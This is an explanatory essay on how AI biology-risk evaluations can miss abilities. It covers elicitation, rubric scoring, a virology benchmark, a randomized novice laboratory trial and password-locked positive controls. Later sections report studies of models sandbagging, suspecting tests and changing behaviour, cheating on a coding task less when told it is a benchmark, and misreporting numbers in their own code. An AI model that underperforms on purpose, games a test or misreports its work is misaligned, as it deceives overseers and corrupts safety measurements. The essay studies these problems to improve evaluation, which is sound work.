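Most of the earlier cases estimate a harmful-output rate from thousands of responses, so one mistaken verdict hardly changes the result. In biology tests, experts write private answer keys to help reach a single verdict on whether a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon.

One clear success shows that the model has the ability. Repeated failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model may have refused, lacked a tool it needed or received poor instructions. *Elicitation* means bringing out an ability through prompting, tools or further training. If elicitation falls short, the test gives a false negative, even when the grader marks every answer correctly. Labelling more answers won't expose the mistake, because the model never produced the answers that would have shown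 the ability.

Refusals are the easiest cause of missed abilities to spot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations. Fable has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Someone who tested only Fable could record failures on tasks that the underlying model can do. Developers can avoid this by testing a version with less safety training, as Anthropic did when it measured how well Claude Opus 5.5 could run a simulated covert influence campaign.

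### From answers to a verdict

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes varied biology tests, including red-teaming by experts, long written tasks in virology, questions about images, multi-step computational work, and trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a weapon.

These tests need different kinds of key. A program can mark multiple-choice questions against a list of correct letters. A person or another language model has to mark long answers using a rubric, which lists points and the marks each is worth. Expert red-teamers may have no key and judge for themselves whether the model's advice would help.

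Rubrics give partial credit, which can make a set of instructions look more useful than it is. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently. The model's average rubric score is 95%, but it gets all 20 steps right only 36% of the time. If a single wrong step ruins the procedure, 36% is the relevant figure. If the user can spot and repair mistakes, the usefulness is somewhere between the two figures, depending on the user.

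Grader error tends to distort results less here than in estimates of rare harm. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the grader accepts 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, the measured score is 61%.

Someone then has to decide from the scores whether the model is dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave significant help of the kind its stricter safeguards were meant for, so it released the model with those safeguards, in effect treating an inconclusive test as positive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses two thresholds, one for making known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) and one for making novel weapons (CB-2). Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

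Anthropic's case on CB-2 rests largely on comparing Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. The two models' performance differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic, these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts. This is reasonable evidence, and it is more informative than a score alone because it identifies what goes wrong. But the argument holds only if the weaknesses belong to the model, and they may instead come from the way the testers used it.

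### A key that experts mostly miss

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), published in 2025, covers laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures knowledge relevant to misuse, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. The test has 279 questions, of which 172 require images. Experts scored 21.1% on the 107 text-only questions.

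The experts may have scored that low because virology is a broad field, and people who work on one family of viruses may not know the practical tricks for another. In that case the key is still a good reference. But the key may instead record one laboratory's habits, and competent people elsewhere would answer differently. The score would then measure agreement with the people who wrote it.

Evaluators can find out why experts missed a question by showing them the key's reasoning. If the experts accept it, they lacked a fact. If they object, evaluators return the question to its writers or send it to a panel like those doctors use for disputed diagnoses. Without this check, evaluators cannot tell whether a model that outscores experts knows more virology or is better at matching the question writers' preferences.

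The key would need many errors to change the overall conclusion. If ten of the 107 answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would still score 91%. Chance matters about as much, since the 95% interval for a model that scores 50% on 107 questions is roughly 40% to 60%.

A more serious problem is that the test doesn't represent novices, who are the focus of much of the concern. Experts write the questions in technical language, but novices don't know which question to ask or whether the answer is any good. If a model gives a correct solution in 2% of attempts, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts will be correct, but that helps only a person who can recognise the correct one. Researchers have to observe novices using a model to learn what they can do with it.

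### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind so far. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each person could attend up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions between June and August 2025.

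The model group could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. All participants received four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. They then worked without an instructor or a written procedure. For each task, they received a goal and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

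The five tasks imitated parts of *reverse genetics*, the construction of a virus from its known genetic sequence. They were accurate pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. Hong and colleagues chose materials that don't fit together so that nobody could combine the tasks into something dangerous. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was success at all three middle tasks.

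Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups, so the staff who measured them didn't know which group a sample came from. This table counts the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as not completing the main outcome. Except for the main outcome, the counts follow from the published differences and ratios:

| Outcome | With models (77) | Internet only (76) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) | One-sided P |
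| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three middle tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Pipetting | 63 (81.8%) | 59 (77.6%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| DNA assembly | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
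| RNA measurement | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, and the model group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in cell culture was significant (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025). This comparison is weaker than the main one because the groups are no longer random once people who missed more sessions are excluded. Hong and colleagues also did not adjust for testing several tasks at once.

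The model group got further even on tasks it didn't finish more often. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group than of the other group completed each step except the final one of DNA assembly. The same people appear at every step and must pass the early steps to reach the later ones, so the 21 favorable results aren't independent evidence. A statistical model that accounts for this ordering gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that access to language models helped people progress.

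The records suggest that DNA assembly went badly because it required analysing sequences and recommending particular fragments and reagents, which the models frequently got wrong. For growing cells, participants could get usable step-by-step instructions. The model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct materials at a similar rate. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

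### What "no significant difference" excludes

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the three middle tasks, a gain of 21.6 percentage points. In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The observed difference was −1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to +6.9. The trial is good evidence against gains as large as those predicted, at least for novices using these models on these tasks.

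The trial provides much less evidence about relative gains. The interval for the ratio reaches 2.62, so the data are compatible with language models more than doubling a low success rate, and also with their cutting it by three-quarters. The range is this wide because there were only nine successes in total. The planned sample would have been big enough only if many more people had succeeded. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

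Because so few participants finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They did this after seeing the results. They estimate that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the three middle tasks alone, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

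These results most plausibly reflect a modest benefit, so it would be wrong to summarize them as "no effect". But the pooled estimate assumes that the five tasks are a fair sample of the tasks that matter. It also depends a good deal on the two easiest tasks, pipetting and cell culture, which account for 217 of the 279 individual successes. A model could help greatly with one decisive step even if its average benefit across tasks is modest.

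### Why a laboratory result is a better reference

A grader who reads a protocol judges whether it should work. In the trial, a machine counted living cells, and DNA sequencing showed whether participants had assembled the right molecule. Deliberately flawed answers have fooled text-based graders, but a fluent wrong answer can't pass these tests. The results also reflect the user's errors as well as the model's, including the error of trusting bad advice.

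The measurement still needs a definition of success. Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original value after the trial ended, because participants had received too little DNA to reach the original one. They did this before learning who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new threshold to favour either group. However, the absolute success rates depend partly on the threshold they chose.

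Using safe materials limits what we can conclude from the trial. Participants worked on separate, simplified tasks in an already equipped laboratory. In a real project, they would also have to obtain the materials, set up the laboratory and combine the steps, and language models might help more or less with those parts than with the trial tasks. Tests that substitute harmless mathematics questions for hazardous requests have the same limitation, though it is smaller here because the techniques are real.

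The models are now well over a year old, and GPT-5 became available to participants only on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended. Users' skill also matters. Judging whether cells look healthy is a visual task, but 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. However, people who used the models more didn't do noticeably better at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, which would involve better models, better tools and more capable users.

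A trial also takes months, while developers release new models every few weeks. A trial is most useful for checking whether the quicker tests predict anything. Those tests were a poor guide in this case, since models that already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks barely changed how many novices finished.

### Measuring elicitation with hidden abilities

A laboratory trial can still miss a model's ability if the participants don't know how to elicit it. To estimate how often a test misses abilities, evaluators need cases where they know the ability is present. In chemistry, a *positive control* is a sample that contains the substance a test is meant to detect. The equivalent for language models is a model that researchers have built to hide something it can do.

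Researchers can create a control by taking a model that reliably solves a set of harmless but difficult tasks and training it to fail them unless the prompt contains a secret password. A second team, which doesn't know the password, then tries to recover the ability with its usual elicitation methods. The share of controls in which the team succeeds is the sensitivity of those methods, just as the share of harmful responses a grader flags is the grader's sensitivity.

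Suppose the team recovers the ability in 80% of controls and never reports an ability in a model that lacks it. If a new model has the ability, the chance of a negative result is 20%. If it doesn't, the chance is 100%. By Bayes' rule,

odds after a negative result = odds before × (1 − Se)/Sp

Here Se is the recovery rate and Sp is the share of models without the ability that correctly test negative. With Se = 0.80 and Sp = 1, a negative result cuts the odds that a model has the ability by a factor of five. A starting probability of 50% falls to 17%, 10% falls to 2%, and 90% falls to 64%.

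False alarms barely affect the inference from a negative result. If elicitation wrongly finds the ability in 10% of models that lack it, a negative result divides the odds that a model has the ability by 4.5 instead of 5. False alarms matter much more for positive results. Further training can teach a model something it couldn't do before, so a success after heavy training may not show a hidden ability. With the same 10% false alarm rate, a positive result multiplies the odds by eight, which raises an initial probability of 10% to only 47%.

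The recovery rate is itself an estimate, and controls are expensive to build. A handful of them leaves the factor very uncertain:

| Controls recovered | 95% interval for the recovery rate | Factor by which a negative result lowers the odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97.5% | 1.8 to 40 |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% | 3.4 to 7.9 |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% | At least 3.2 |
| 72 of 72 | 95% to 100% | At least 20 |

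A perfect record on ten controls therefore guarantees less than a factor of five. The 100 controls in the second row also have to be different in kind, because a hundred copies of one model, each with a different password, would mostly test how well the team deals with that model.

In December 2025, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, published a related "auditing game" that evaluated ten methods of detecting *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. Using several methods helps only if they fail on different models. If two methods each recover 80% of hidden abilities and fail independently, both miss only 4%, and a negative result from both lowers the odds of a hidden ability by a factor of 25. If they fail on the same models, the factor is five, the same as for one method alone. Unlike evaluators with unlabelled responses, a team with controls can measure how often the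 methods fail together by trying both on every control.

The main doubt is whether the controls resemble real missed abilities. A password is a crude way to hide an ability, and further training may undo it easily. A model may also fail because it lacks a tool it needs, or because the task calls for an approach the testers haven't thought of. Controls built to hide an ability don't represent either case. Suppose half of all missed abilities are like the controls, and the team recovers 80% of those but only 20% of the others. The overall recovery rate is then 50%, so a negative result lowers the odds of a missed ability by a factor of two, rather than the five implied by the controls alone.

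The same formula can be used to work out how much the laboratory trial's main result should change anyone's mind, with *power*, the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size, in place of the recovery rate. Hong and colleagues estimated their power at 36% if access to language models doubled the odds of completing the three tasks, and at 73% if it tripled them. The test had at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. A non-significant result therefore lowers the odds of a doubling, compared with no effect, by a factor of about 1.5, and the odds of a tripling by a factor of about 3.5. The full data are somewhat more informative than the lack of significance alone.

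### Models that suspect a test

A positive control that always hides an ability doesn't represent a model that hides it only when it detects a test. According to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, AISI found in 2025 that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models' covert capabilities might be stronger, and their awareness of being evaluated more common, than the company believes.

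That awareness is now common in at least some tests. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings from AISI. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

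This can distort any rate measured before release. Let w be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, v the harmful-output rate in those runs, and u the rate in the others. The evaluation measures

w·v + (1 − w)·u

Suppose w is 0.96, v is 0.1% and u is 5%. The measured rate is 0.3%. If the model suspects a test in only 20% of real conversations, and otherwise behaves as it did in the evaluation, the rate after release is 4%, nearly 14 times the measured rate. Even with a perfect grader and a million test runs, the measured rate would still be 0.3%, because the error comes from the test conditions and not from the labels.

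Evaluators might try to use only the runs in which the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. With 96% of runs showing suspicion, that leaves 40 out of 1,000. If none of the 40 is harmful, the true rate of harm in such runs could still be as high as 7%, whereas finding no harm in all 1,000 would seem to rule out a rate above 0.3%. The 40 runs may also be unusual, and a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

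A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on it, so the 96% doesn't measure the size of the distortion. Anthropic has tried to measure when awareness affects choices by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity during simulated conversations and having a grading model score how far awareness of a test shaped what the model did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of transcripts the score was high enough to indicate that awareness had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

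A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual, which would make the measured harmful-output rate too low. It might also comply with a dangerous-looking request because it judges the scenario to be fake and harmless, which would make the rate too high. On a test of ability, it might deliberately do worse than it could.

An experiment can measure this effect by changing only whether the model has reason to believe it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude models a task that invited cheating, with and without an added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the line, Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, and the older Fable 5.1 cheated in 53% instead of 57%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers a single task, and cheating on a coding problem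 is very different from helping with biological weapons. Still, the drop for Fable 5.2 is too large to ignore, and even the 34% may be too low, because the model could have suspected a test without the added line.

In the same experiments, peralice at first thought the grader was wrong to mark some runs as cheating, because Fable 5.2's explanations seemed honest. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. An auditor who read only the explanations would have recorded those runs as false alarms and underestimated the grader's specificity.

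Adding a line about testing to the prompt can show that a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, but it can't show how the model behaves when it suspects nothing. Evaluators could reduce suspicion by using realistic tasks, or by replaying ordinary conversations with one request changed. For tests of ability, they could build models that fail only when the task looks like an evaluation, and use them as positive controls to check whether elicitation recovers the ability.

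Measurements after release avoid some of this, and they are necessary anyway because safeguards change. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests with 542 expert-written biology prompts, ranging from benign questions to topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict. Between early October and early November 2026, most models' results stayed flat, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign prompts to answering 57%. The prompts measure refusals, not biological ability, so the jump shows that a refusal rate published at launch can be out of date within weeks.
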